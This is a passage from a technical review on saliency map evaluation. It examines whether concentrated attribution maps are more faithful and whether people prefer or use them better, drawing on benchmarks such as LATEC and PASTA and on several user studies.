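The broadest of these comparisons is LATEC, a benchmark by Klein and colleagues. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, six for robustness to small changes, and three for complexity (the Gini index, entropy and a count of values above a threshold). The data are images, three-dimensional medical volumes and point clouds, which describe an object as a set of points in space. For each kind of data, Klein and colleagues used three datasets, two convolutional networks and a transformer. This gave 7,560 combinations, each scored on 50 examples. The metrics have different scales, so Klein and colleagues compared the methods by rank. Rank 1 for complexity means the most concentrated maps.

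On images, the most and least focused methods are evidence against the idea that focus and faithfulness go together. Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over a sample of baselines, has the best average rank for faithfulness on both kinds of network but comes last on all three complexity metrics. Layer-wise relevance propagation comes first on all three complexity metrics, but 11th or lower on ten of the 11 faithfulness metrics. Klein and colleagues explain that it attributes the prediction to a very small set of pixels and misses others that matter. Its implementation may also have lowered its faithfulness scores, since on transformers they had to use a rule that does not keep the total relevance constant.

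Klein and colleagues do not report a correlation between the two kinds of rank, but their published averages are enough to calculate one. A positive value means that methods with more concentrated maps tend to rank as more faithful:

| Data | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Images | −0.27 | −0.06 |
| Volumes | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Point clouds | 0.58 | 0.71 |

These Spearman correlations are computed from only 11 to 17 methods, some of them closely related, so the smaller values could easily be due to chance. Without Expected Gradients, the correlations for images are −0.12 and 0.08.

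The correlations are higher for volumes partly because of how some methods build their maps. Grad-CAM and its relatives enlarge a coarse grid, and Klein and colleagues found the resulting maps blockier and less focused on volumes than on images. Grad-CAM has the third-best faithfulness rank of 14 methods on images with convolutional networks, but the worst on volumes. Without the three methods in this family, the correlations for volumes fall to 0.34 and 0.56, so these methods explain only part of the pattern. The faithfulness ranks for volumes are also less informative than they look. Three of the 11 metrics rank all 17 methods identically, so what may be a single result counts three times in the average.

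Averages also obscure large disagreements between faithfulness metrics. On images, one attention-based method ranks first on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. It ranks first when the metric hides its top-ranked single pixels, but 16th when the metric hides its top-ranked superpixels.

To measure this disagreement, Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks that different metrics gave a method varied significantly less than random ranks would. For four methods, including Score-CAM and DeepLIFT, they did so in only about 27 per cent of cases, averaged over the three kinds of metric. For occlusion, which slides a blank square over the image, the faithfulness ranks never varied significantly less than random ones. Occlusion did well on metrics that also hid whole regions and badly on those that hid pixels in small steps, so part of its score depends on how closely the metric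 resembles the method.

The three complexity metrics agreed almost completely. But none of them depends on where the pixels lie, so their agreement does not show that they measure what a person would call focus.

### Concentrated attention inside a transformer

Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) report a positive result in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*. Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention heads. For n patches, each head has an n by n table of weights that describe how much each patch draws on every other. The paper's method, GradSkip, gives some heads more influence than others when it traces relevance back to the image.

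Buratti and colleagues compared how concentrated the heads were with the insertion score minus the deletion score. The Gini index had a Spearman correlation of 0.387 with this score. They then built explanations from only a quarter of the heads at a time and compared them with explanations from all heads:

| Heads used | Change in score, ranked by Gini index | Change in score, ranked by entropy |
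|---|---|---|
| Most concentrated quarter | +0.264 | +0.252 |
| Second quarter | +0.057 | +0.044 |
| Third quarter | −0.025 | +0.026 |
| Least concentrated quarter | −0.091 | −0.038 |

The paper also reports a correlation of +0.368 for entropy, without explaining the sign. Because high entropy means spread, a positive correlation would mean that spread heads do better. The results by quarter show the opposite, so the raw correlation is presumably negative, and the reported figure is either its absolute value or a correlation with reversed entropy.

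The finding concerns weights inside the network, and a head with concentrated weights does not always produce a concentrated map. If each of 196 patches attends only to itself, the head's table of attention weights has 196 equal nonzero entries out of 38,416, and its Gini index is 0.995. The index is the same if all 196 patches attend only to the patch on the dog's nose. But adding up the attention each patch receives gives a perfectly even map in the first case and a single bright patch in the second.

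Choosing heads by concentration alone also worked poorly. GradSkip combines the Gini index with a measure of how strongly the gradients flow through each head. With equal weight on both, it scored 0.45 when the mean colour replaced hidden pixels. The score fell to 0.33 with the Gini index alone and to 0.35 with the gradient measure alone. The researchers tuned this balance on the same score, which probably inflates the combination's score. Still, a head can clearly be focused on something that has little influence on the prediction.

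Buratti and colleagues go further and attribute GradSkip's faithfulness to its sharp isolation of relevant regions. They support this with a test on a segmentation network, where GradSkip's maps overlapped with outlined objects far better than Finer-CAM's, which are broader (0.371 against 0.104). This overlap is evidence about localisation rather than faithfulness.

### Pruned networks

Focus can also change because the network changes. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. They removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their starting values, retrained the network, and repeated the cycle. With 70 per cent of the weights removed, accuracy was 83.99 per cent, compared with 84.15 per cent for the full network.

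At each stage they computed the Gini index of two kinds of map and tested faithfulness with ROAD, a deletion test that fills removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours. Plain gradient maps were most concentrated at about 10 per cent pruning and most faithful at 20 per cent, so concentration and faithfulness rose more or less together. Integrated Gradients maps were most concentrated at about 20 per cent. Their faithfulness had hardly changed by then, improved only beyond 30 per cent, and was highest at 50 to 70 per cent, where the maps looked noisier again.

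The noise may be partly accurate. Suwal and colleagues also extracted the visual patterns that the network used to recognise parachutes. From 30 per cent pruning onward, these patterns increasingly mixed the parachute with water and unrelated textures, and the network relied more on the background. A map that shows more background could therefore describe the pruned network better. The evidence comes from one architecture and an easy dataset, and the patterns were studied for only one class.

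### How far the metrics can be trusted

A correlation between focus and faithfulness is only as informative as the faithfulness metric behind it. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) borrowed methods for checking such metrics from psychological testing in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. In their analogy each image is a rater, and the attribution methods are a battery of tests. If a metric is reliable, different images should lead to similar rankings of the methods. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

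α = 1 − D_o/D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones give about 0.

Tomsett and colleagues tested deletion-style metrics on four attribution methods and an edge detector, using one network and 10,000 small photographs. The metrics could be unreliable for individual maps, were sensitive to details such as the colour of the replacement pixels, and did not all measure the same property. A method's good average score is therefore weak evidence that its map of a particular photograph is faithful.

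Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) got more consistent rankings in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*. They arranged four photographs in a square mosaic, two of them from the class to be explained, and measured how much of a map's positive weight fell on those two. With a ResNet50, alpha for this measure was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all ImageNet classes. With a smaller network, alpha stayed below 0.6.

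A reliable metric can still be invalid. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method could get perfect scores by marking a single pixel in the right photograph, even though that map would not help anyone. Like the share of weight on an object, their measure can rise just because a map is more concentrated. Using it to test faithfulness would therefore create part of the correlation between focus and faithfulness.

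Another check is to include maps that explain nothing. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, added three such maps to those from nine real methods. One consisted of random values, one came from an edge detector, and one was the same smooth blob in the centre of every image. They scored all 12 with 14 metrics on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 smaller ones. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummy maps poorly. With a ResNet50, two deletion-style metrics ranked the random map highly. Another metric ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on the other.

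The random map's success helps to separate the effect of concentration from that of scatter. Its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its Gini index is only about a third, but deleting its pixels in order produces speckle that can disrupt a classifier. Stassin and colleagues note that gradient methods, whose maps are sparse and finely detailed, usually beat other methods on some faithfulness metrics. Those metrics could seem to reward focus when they are responding to the speckle.

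The Gini index and entropy also ranked the methods almost identically, with Kendall correlations of 0.94 to 1.0, so using both adds little evidence about focus. Neither complexity nor any other family of metrics correlated significantly with faithfulness. But with 12 maps and a correction for many comparisons, the study could have detected only strong relationships.

### Different questions call for different maps

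Elisha and colleagues argue that faithfulness scores are also incomplete because they usually test an answer to only one question, such as "Why husky?". A user may want to know why the classifier chose a husky and not another breed, or why it saw a dog at all. They classify such questions by whether they concern a class by itself or in contrast with an alternative, and by whether they concern a narrow class such as "husky" or a broad group such as "dog".

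An invented classifier shows how the right extent of a map can depend on the question. It adds up contributions from four patches. For "husky" these are 3 from the head, 2 from the body, 1 from the tail and 0 from the grass. For "malamute" they are 0, 2, 1 and 0. If we take the average of the two breeds as the score for "dog", the maps are:

| Question | Head | Body | Tail | Grass | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
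| Why husky? | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Why husky and not malamute? | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Why dog? | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |

All three maps describe the same classifier exactly. The body disappears from the contrast because it supports both breeds equally, even though it is the strongest evidence for "dog". If two breeds differed mainly in their fur, the contrast would cover most of the animal, so contrasts do not always shrink a map.

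A standard deletion test can also measure something other than what the user intended. If husky and malamute were the only classes, hiding the body would lower both scores by 2 and leave the probability of "husky" unchanged. A test based on that probability would detect only the effect of the head, while one based on the raw husky score would also detect the effects of the body and tail.

Elisha and colleagues therefore propose four metrics for contrasts and groups. All of them black out the top-ranked 10 to 90 per cent of the image in steps and take the area under the resulting curve. For "Why car and not truck?", the quantity at each step is

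½ · (average fall in the car classes + average rise in the truck classes)

Elisha and colleagues tested ten methods on four networks. Iterated Integrated Attributions scored best on all four metrics. It is an earlier method from the same group that combines gradients from several layers. Integrated Gradients scored worst on both convolutional networks, and they blame its diffuse maps, which highlight many regions that do not distinguish the classes.

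In LATEC, however, Integrated Gradients has the third most concentrated image maps of all 17 methods. Both descriptions can be right, because the complexity metrics don't measure how widely the bright pixels are scattered. Integrated Gradients is evidence for or against a link between focus and faithfulness, depending on whether focus means unequal weights or a compact shape.

Elisha and colleagues sometimes assume that focused maps are more faithful. When their preferred method came only third on an older contrastive metric, they called the result inconsistent with the method's focused maps and took it as a sign that the metric was flawed. The metric may be flawed, but they reach that conclusion by assuming that focus indicates quality, which is the point in question.

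They also conclude from the higher group scores that groups are easier to explain than single classes. But the two sets of scores come from different formulas, and their scale is unclear. The score for "Why car?" averages the fall in probability over at least five classes whose probabilities add up to no more than 1, so it could not exceed 20 per cent, yet the published values are as high as 46.57. The rankings of methods within each metric are safer to use than comparisons between metrics.

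### What a correlation can show

Focus and faithfulness can be correlated without either causing the other. Across methods, enlarging a coarse grid can both blur a map and misplace its evidence. Across networks, pruning and adversarial training both change which evidence the classifier uses, and adversarial training also made maps more concentrated. Across photographs, a small object on a plain background may produce both a concentrated map and a steep deletion curve, because hiding a few patches removes the whole object.

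Such a correlation can still suggest what to try. Buratti and colleagues had a reason to favour concentrated heads, and they could then test whether favouring them improved the scores. But the correlation does not show that sharpening a finished map would make it more faithful, and sharpening it with a softmax would not change its deletion score.

To isolate the effect of focus, an experiment must keep the photograph, network and method fixed and change only how widely the map spreads its weight. Myana and colleagues came close with their temperature sweep, although changing the temperature could also reorder the pixels. Fidelity peaked at a middle temperature, so a single correlation coefficient between focus and fidelity would describe their results badly. It would be positive if the tested temperatures were all above the best one, negative if they were all below it, and perhaps close to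 zero if they were on both sides.

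## Which maps people rate as good explanations

The usual reason for rewarding focused maps is that people find them easier to understand. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanations for object detectors, adds that focus can influence how much users trust the model. If this is right, people who compare several maps should tend to prefer the more concentrated ones. In the studies that have asked people which maps they prefer, they dislike noise and clutter, but they also object when a map leaves out part of the object.

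The most direct test would show people the same map of one decision at several softmax temperatures and ask them to rate each version. No published study seems to have done this. The closest experiment varied how much of a map people could see.

### One map at nine display settings

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people to judge how well Grad-CAM maps matched an outlined object. The photographs came from ImageNet and the maps from a ResNet-50. A third of the participants saw each map as a mask showing only the region above a threshold, a third saw it as five contour lines, and a third saw it as a heatmap.

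Each participant completed 60 trials. In each trial, they saw nine views of the same map in a three-by-three grid and selected every view they thought captured the object faithfully, which could be none. The views differed only in their display settings. Masks varied in their threshold, contours in the level of their lowest line, and heatmaps in the lower and upper values beyond which the colour stopped changing.

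Zhao and colleagues chose maps that fitted their objects imperfectly. They sorted them by each map's bright region, the part with values above the midpoint between the map's lowest and highest. A map overshot the object if this region covered at least 75 per cent of the object but no more than 25 per cent of the region lay on it. A map undershot if the region covered no more than 25 per cent of the object but at least 75 per cent of the region lay on it. An overshooting region was therefore at least three times as large as the object, and an undershooting one at most a third as large. Each participant judged 20 maps of each kind and 20 that partially overlapped the object.

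People accepted 3.59 of the nine views on average when the map overshot the object, and 2.41 when it undershot. They accepted more views of overshooting maps drawn as contours (4.24) or heatmaps (3.90) than as masks (2.63). Contours and heatmaps show that the extra area is dimmer than the centre, so a viewer can give it less weight, whereas a mask shows everything above the threshold as equally important. Showing these differences in brightness also helped when a map had gaps. For a map that was dim across a polar bear's waist, one participant accepted six heatmap views, while another accepted only three masks, which split the bear in two.

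The instructions may have contributed to this preference for coverage. Zhao and colleagues told participants that the bright regions should mostly cover the object, mostly stay within it, and include its most characteristic parts. A map that overshoots the object typically fails only by spilling over the edge, while one that undershoots fails to cover the object and may also miss its characteristic parts. We therefore can't tell how much coverage people would want without these instructions. Participants also judged whether the map aligned with an object, not whether it explained a decision.

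The settings people accepted are more informative about extent. People favoured lower thresholds for undershooting maps, which enlarged the visible region, and higher thresholds for overshooting maps, which shrank it. The photograph, the network and the order of the pixels stayed the same across the nine views, so these choices come close to isolating extent. People preferred regions whose size fitted the object rather than small or large regions in general, whereas the Gini index of a mask always rises as the mask shrinks.

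### Coverage and tidiness

Zhao and colleagues also found that people accepted fewer views of maps with high entropy, particularly when the map overshot the object. One such map, of a rose hip, had a complicated pattern of bright areas, and a participant accepted only two of its heatmap views. A simpler map that overshot a bird had six views accepted.

This does not show that people prefer maps with their weight on a few patches, because the entropy here describes the variety of brightness levels in a map. The entropy that Bhatt and colleagues use as a measure of complexity describes how many patches share the weight. The two can move in opposite directions. Take a map of the dog photograph in which the head, body and tail are equally bright and the grass is black, and compare it with the earlier map at T = 0.5, where the head has 87 per cent of the weight. To measure the variety of levels,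 we rescale both maps to run from 0 to 1 and sort the patches into ten equal bands of brightness:

| Map | Entropy of the weight (nats) | Entropy of the levels (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dog, equally bright | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| Mostly the head (T = 0.5) | 0.46 | 1.04 |

The map of the whole dog is more spread out but has less variety, because its patches are either fully bright or black. In practice, Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps with low entropy tended to have highly concentrated bright regions, so spread and variety were probably correlated in their experiment.

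Counting accepted views may also exaggerate the effect. A map with only two levels looks the same at nearly every threshold, so someone who accepts one view has reason to accept them all. A map with many levels changes with the threshold, so fewer of its views will fit the object. Zhao and colleagues give this explanation themselves. Entropy's overall effect on the count was uncertain (coefficient −0.48, with a margin of 0.80), but higher entropy clearly lowered the chance that people accepted a given mask or contour view.

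The results make sense if people want two things from a map. One is coverage of the object. The other could be called tidiness, meaning a clear edge, few stray bright spots and little haze. A map can have both, and the Gini index measures neither. Suppose a photograph has 196 patches, of which the dog fills 60 and its head ten:

| Map | Coverage of the dog | Tidy? | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
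| Head only, evenly bright | 1/6 | Yes | 0.95 |
| Ten scattered patches on the dog | 1/6 | No | 0.95 |
| Whole dog, evenly bright | Full | Yes | 0.69 |
| Whole dog, with haze at a fifth of its brightness everywhere else | Full | No | 0.38 |

The index is the same for a map that highlights a solid head as for one that highlights scattered dots. It is lower for a map of the whole dog than for the dots, although participants in Zhao's experiment would probably have preferred the whole dog. Removing haze from a map raises the index without reducing coverage, so people who prefer tidy maps can appear to prefer concentrated ones.

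*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) tested explanations that highlight a concept, such as the position of an animal's legs, across several images. Thirty-eight participants said in their own words that they expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One complained that the highlighting always covered at least the whole animal, when only the legs and parts of the spine should have been marked. People therefore judge completeness by the feature they think the explanation is about.

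Prabhakaran and colleagues asked 43 people to choose the most interpretable of several maps shown side by side. Their own method, which attributes the decision to connected shapes in the picture, won 60.1 per cent of the trials. A method that divides the image into a tree of regions won 24.6 per cent, and Grad-CAM, which produces blurry maps, won 15.2 per cent. Clear edges may have helped, but the methods also differ in which regions they highlight and how much of the image they cover, so the preference cannot be attributed to clear edges alone.

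Another approach lets people choose how much of the image the map covers. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. In one version of the heatmap, people could use a slider to grow or shrink a mask. Sliders for two other kinds of explanation added or removed named concepts or example image regions.

Across the three kinds, 12 participants said that the sliders made explanations less overwhelming. Eight used them to reduce the amount of information, and seven to add it gradually. Some people evidently wanted to start with a little information and then see more, which a single fixed map does not allow. But the sliders did not significantly raise participants' ratings of how well they understood the model.

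### Sharper maps from retrained classifiers

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared maps from classifiers trained in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training that also smooths the network's internal grids. Chalasani and colleagues had found that adversarial training makes maps more concentrated.

The reason for smoothing comes from a simple model with one layer, f(x) = H(w · x), where w is the list of weights and H is a smooth function. The gradient map of this model is H′(w · x)w. If noise changes the image from x to x′, the map changes by at most

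max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

A function that curves less therefore gives steadier maps, though this is only a guide for deep networks. Even in the simple model, people would hardly see a difference between maps rescaled to the same range, because every map is a multiple of w and noise changes its overall strength but not its pattern.

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made attribution maps steadier when they added noise to the image. But the maps could still change considerably even when the class scores barely moved. To reduce this, they blurred the activation grids near the start of the network, remixed the channels of the result using learned weights, and added it back to the original grids.

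They then recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students saw plain gradient maps for 20 images, ten of clothing from the FMNIST dataset and ten from CIFAR-10, and did not know which classifier each map came from. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Finally, they compared the three classifiers' maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

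| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Gini index, FMNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gini index, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness (ROAD), FMNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness (ROAD), CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
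| Accuracy, FMNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

Adversarial training raised the Gini index by about 0.2 and the sufficiency rating by 0.91 points, as we would expect if people like concentrated maps. Smoothing then raised the rating by another 0.34 points and more than doubled the share of first choices. Greater concentration cannot explain this second improvement, because the Gini index fell by 0.01.

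The students' comments suggest why they rated the maps as they did. They described the maps from ordinary training as "too noisy", and those from adversarial training as "sharper but incomplete" because structure around the object was missing. They praised the smoothed version for showing the important features without too much noise and for matching the object better. Adversarial training made the maps tidier but less complete, and smoothing seems to have restored some of what was missing. The Gini index would not detect this change if scattered pixels joined up into a recognisable outline while the total inequality stayed the same.

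Steadiness under noise is a less likely explanation for the students' ratings, because each student saw only one map per image and classifier and could not see how much the map would change if the image changed. Smoothing may have improved both the maps' measured steadiness and their appearance to the students.

The ratings are weak evidence of the classifiers' quality. Trust rose by about a point with adversarial training, although accuracy on ordinary images fell by about ten percentage points. Faithfulness, measured by the ROAD deletion test, barely changed. The two adversarially trained classifiers differ in trust by 0.06 points. Bhusal and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but their tests treat the many ratings from each student as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

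The maps also explain three different classifiers. Each map may have accurately shown what its classifier relied on, whether that was cleaner evidence or scattered pixels. The study therefore shows that people liked the maps of the smoothed classifier. It does not show that they would like a smoothed map of the original classifier, or that such a map would be accurate.

### Twenty methods and 633,000 ratings

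*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) introduces PASTA, a much larger dataset of ratings that makes it possible to compare many methods on the same classifiers. It was built from 1,000 images and 20 explanation methods. Fourteen of the methods produce heatmaps, and six explain the decision in terms of named concepts such as "wheel" or "beak". Five annotators answered six questions about each of roughly 21,100 explanations, for a total of 633,000 ratings.

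All of these ratings came from 24 people based in India, aged 19 to 37, whom the researchers had trained for the task. The large number of ratings reduces random error but does not make the sample more diverse. The paper also reports 147 explanations per annotator, which does not fit the total, since five judgements of every explanation would require about 4,400 from each person.

For four of the questions, annotators rated a single explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it matched how they would explain the predicted class themselves, whether they could trust it, whether it was easy to understand, and whether people of different backgrounds could understand it. For the other two, they rated how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the image slightly or strongly.

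Annotators rated the explanations higher for being easy to understand (3.46 on average) than for being convincing (2.83 for matching their own explanation). A map can be easy to understand even when it highlights the wrong thing. Annotators also tended to prefer heatmaps to concept-based explanations.

Kazmierczak and colleagues then compared the ratings of heatmaps with automatic metrics. These are the Pearson correlations:

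| Question | Gini index | Faithfulness (ROAD) | Change in the map under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches my own explanation | −0.137 | 0.029 | −0.262 |
| Can be trusted | −0.134 | 0.030 | −0.258 |
| Easy to understand | −0.080 | 0.035 | −0.164 |
| Widely understandable | −0.079 | 0.033 | −0.176 |

More concentrated maps got slightly lower ratings on all four questions, including ease of understanding, which is supposed to be the main benefit of concentration. The relationship is very weak. The Gini index accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings where the correlation is −0.137, and less than 1 per cent where it is −0.080. These small correlations are statistically significant because there are so many ratings.

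Faithfulness was almost unrelated to the ratings too. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured it by combining how little the prediction changes when they disturb the map's low-ranked pixels with how much it changes when they disturb the high-ranked ones. The largest correlation with any rating was 0.111, which they got by replacing pixels with black patches instead of using ROAD. They conclude that human ratings and faithfulness metrics measure different aspects of an explanation. This agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that people judge plausibility, not faithfulness.

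Ratings were most strongly related to stability. Maps that changed less under noise got better ratings, even on questions that were not about change. Perhaps unstable methods also produce maps that look noisier. This would fit the comments Bhusal and colleagues collected, but the correlation alone is not enough to show it.

The overall correlations mix different networks, which could hide a relationship within each one. Calculated from the published averages for each method, the Spearman correlation between a method's Gini index and its rating for matching the annotator's own explanation is −0.23 for 12 methods on ResNet50, −0.61 for 13 on a vision transformer (ViT), and −0.74 for 11 on CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. Within each network, methods with more concentrated maps tended to get lower ratings. But several of these methods are closely related to Grad-CAM, so they provide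 less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated methods would.

Some of the averages also show how much depends on things other than concentration:

| Method and network | Gini index | Matches my own explanation | Easy to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, ResNet50 | 0.12 | 2.51 | 3.21 |
| LIME, ViT | 0.15 | 3.00 | 3.55 |
| FullGrad, ResNet50 | 0.40 | 3.50 | 3.86 |
| FullGrad, ViT | 0.38 | 2.28 | 3.16 |
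| Grad-CAM, ResNet50 | 0.65 | 3.22 | 3.67 |
| Eigen-CAM, ResNet50 | 0.79 | 3.12 | 3.65 |
| Eigen-Grad-CAM, ViT | 0.83 | 2.00 | 2.90 |

FullGrad, which combines gradients from the input and from the layers inside the network, got the best rating on ResNet50 and one of the worst on the transformer. Its maps were about equally concentrated on both networks, so the difference must come from something the Gini index does not measure, such as where the bright areas lie or how noisy they look. On ResNet50, LIME had the most even maps and the lowest rating, so spreading the weight further does not guarantee a better rating either.

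### A score that predicts ratings

Because ratings are expensive, Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a model to predict them. An existing vision-language model turns the photograph, with the heatmap laid over it, into a list of numbers. A small network combines these numbers with the predicted class and returns a rating. The researchers trained it to reproduce the most common of the five annotators' answers and tested it on images and methods it had not seen.

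The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual ratings was about 0.50 for the question about matching one's own explanation, but only 0.25 for ease of understanding. For a single annotator, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.72, though these are somewhat inflated because the annotator's own answer helps determine the most common one. The score is therefore a rough substitute for a group of raters, and a poor one for ease of understanding, which matters most for claims about simplicity.

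Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the learned score with an earlier benchmark, which measures how far maps differ from a model of the regions people would highlight. They call the two rankings of methods consistent. Both put Guided Backpropagation last, but the benchmark puts RISE clearly ahead of Grad-CAM, while the learned score puts RISE slightly behind (3.11 against 3.15).

The score can still reveal visible defects. When the researchers explained increasingly large versions of CLIP, the predicted ratings fell for methods that build their maps from the network's internal activations, but not for methods that alter the image. They suspect that bright specks in the background of the maps caused the fall, since large transformers are known to store information at a few positions where it has little to do with what the picture shows.

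But the score has no access to the classifier. If two classifiers predict "dog" and their maps look the same, both maps get the same score, even if one classifier relies on the dog and the other on the lawn. The researchers also based all their applications on the question of whether an explanation matches the annotator's own. A high score therefore means a map probably shows what people expect, and a faithful map of an unexpected decision is likely to score badly.

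For each image, one application compares heatmaps from several methods and picks the one with the highest predicted rating. It chose FullGrad for almost half of the images. The chosen maps had an average faithfulness of 0.0627, against 0.0579 over all methods. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that the selection made explanations more interpretable without making them less faithful. This is a weak test, because they compared the selection with the average over all methods and not with the most faithful method.

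The risk is greater when the score helps to create the map. Kazmierczak and colleagues changed RISE, which normally weights its random masks by the classifier's score alone, so that each mask's weight became

w = λ · S_PASTA + (1 − λ) · S_class

where S_PASTA is the predicted rating, S_class is the classifier's score, and λ runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that one mask reveals the lawn and another reveals the dog, and that both scores run from 0 to 1. The classifier relies on the lawn, so its scores are 0.8 for the lawn and 0.3 for the dog. The predicted ratings are 0.2 for the lawn and 0.9 for the dog. With λ = 0, the weights are 0.8 and 0.3, and the lawn is brighter. With λ = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 0.6, and the dog is brighter. The second map would please more people, but it would hide the classifier's mistake.

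In the researchers' examples, a moderate λ made the maps slightly more precise and left fewer ambiguous areas. At λ = 1, where the classifier's score no longer counts, the maps showed some spurious regions of interest and missed others. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that such maps may be useless as explanations. They also noticed that the score favours large heatmaps. Tuning a method to this score would therefore tend to produce more spread maps, while tuning it to the Gini index would produce more concentrated ones, even for the same classifier.

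## Whether people do better at tasks with concentrated or spread maps

A map that highlights the dog may please people, but if the classifier relies on the lawn, the map will mislead anyone who has to guess what the classifier will do with a dog on a beach. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that a map is useful. To measure usefulness, researchers give people a task with right and wrong answers. Common tasks are:

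- predicting which class the classifier will choose for a new image
- estimating how often it classifies images of a certain class correctly
- deciding whether a label it has given is right
- classifying an image oneself with the map's help

How concentrated a map should be may depend on the task. The dog classifier builds its "husky" score from 3 for the head, 2 for the body, 1 for the tail and 0 for the grass. All three dog maps show that it relies on the animal and not the lawn, because they rank the patches in the same order. Predicting how much of the score will disappear if a fence hides the head is harder. The true answer is half, but someone who reads off the head's weight would answer 86 per cent with the map at T = 0.5, 64 per cent at T = 1 and 35 per cent at T = 4. The most concentrated map gives the worst answer for this classifier, but it would give the best one for a classifier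 that relied almost entirely on the head.

### Broad regions, segments and edges

Kares and colleagues compared three methods whose maps cover visibly different amounts of the image. Grad-CAM highlights broad regions, LIME picks out segments of the photograph, and Guided Backpropagation, which lets only positive gradients pass back through the network, mostly traces edges. Before collecting data, they registered a prediction that people would prefer Guided Backpropagation and do better with it, because their initial reading suggested that human perception favours edges over surfaces. They later found the literature more divided, so they posed open questions in the paper instead.

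The 175 people recruited for the study had degrees in information and communication technology, and the main analyses cover 166 of them. Each person worked with only one kind of map. In each of 12 trials, participants saw three photographs of one ImageNet class with maps from a ResNet50. They estimated the percentage of images in that class that the network classifies correctly, then judged which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

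| Measure | Grad-CAM | LIME | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single images | 37% | 40% | 39% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.41 | 3.34 |
| Insertion (high is good) | 0.901 | 0.874 | 0.850 |
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.127 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
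| Monotonicity (high is good) | 0.734 | 0.486 | 0.830 |
| Change in the map under small perturbations (low is good) | 0.910 | 0.901 | 1.673 |
| Share of weight in the object's box (high is good) | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Entropy | 10.49 | 10.11 | 9.30 |
| "Sparseness" | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

Monotonicity is the correlation between the map's values and the class probability as pixels are restored to the image.

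The Grad-CAM group estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than either of the other groups. On single images, it significantly outperformed only the LIME group. The LIME and Guided Backpropagation groups did not differ significantly on either task.

Grad-CAM's advantage is small. Even with its maps, people's estimates of the true accuracy were off by 18 points on average, and they misjudged 37 per cent of individual images, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The experiment had no group without maps, so it can rank the three methods but cannot show that any of them helped.

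Average trust and satisfaction ratings differed by at most about 0.1 points. Given the margins of error, the real difference could be as large as 0.4 points, but the ratings clearly did not indicate which maps people would use best.

### What the complexity metrics predicted

Kares and colleagues expected concise maps to be easier to understand because they draw attention to a few key regions. Guided Backpropagation is the most concise of the three methods, with the lowest entropy, and Grad-CAM is the least. If the maps measured 224 by 224 pixels (about 50,000 in total), the usual input size for this network, the effective number of pixels is about 11,000 for Guided Backpropagation, 25,000 for LIME and 36,000 for Grad-CAM.

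The other complexity metric, Sparseness, probably ranks all three methods in the same order, but Kares and colleagues seem to have read its scale in reverse. They treat low Sparseness as a sign of a concise map, which would make Grad-CAM the most concise method. However, they computed the metric with Quantus, a software toolkit in which Sparseness is the Gini index, and a high Gini index means a concentrated map. If they did reverse the scale, Guided Backpropagation has the best value on five of the seven metrics instead of four.

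This also changes the relationship between complexity and performance. For each method and each metric, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to predict people's errors in estimating accuracy. A positive coefficient means that higher values of the metric went with larger errors. An asterisk marks a significant result:

| Method | Entropy | Sparseness | Maps that went with smaller errors |
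|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −15.26* | 13.97 | More spread |
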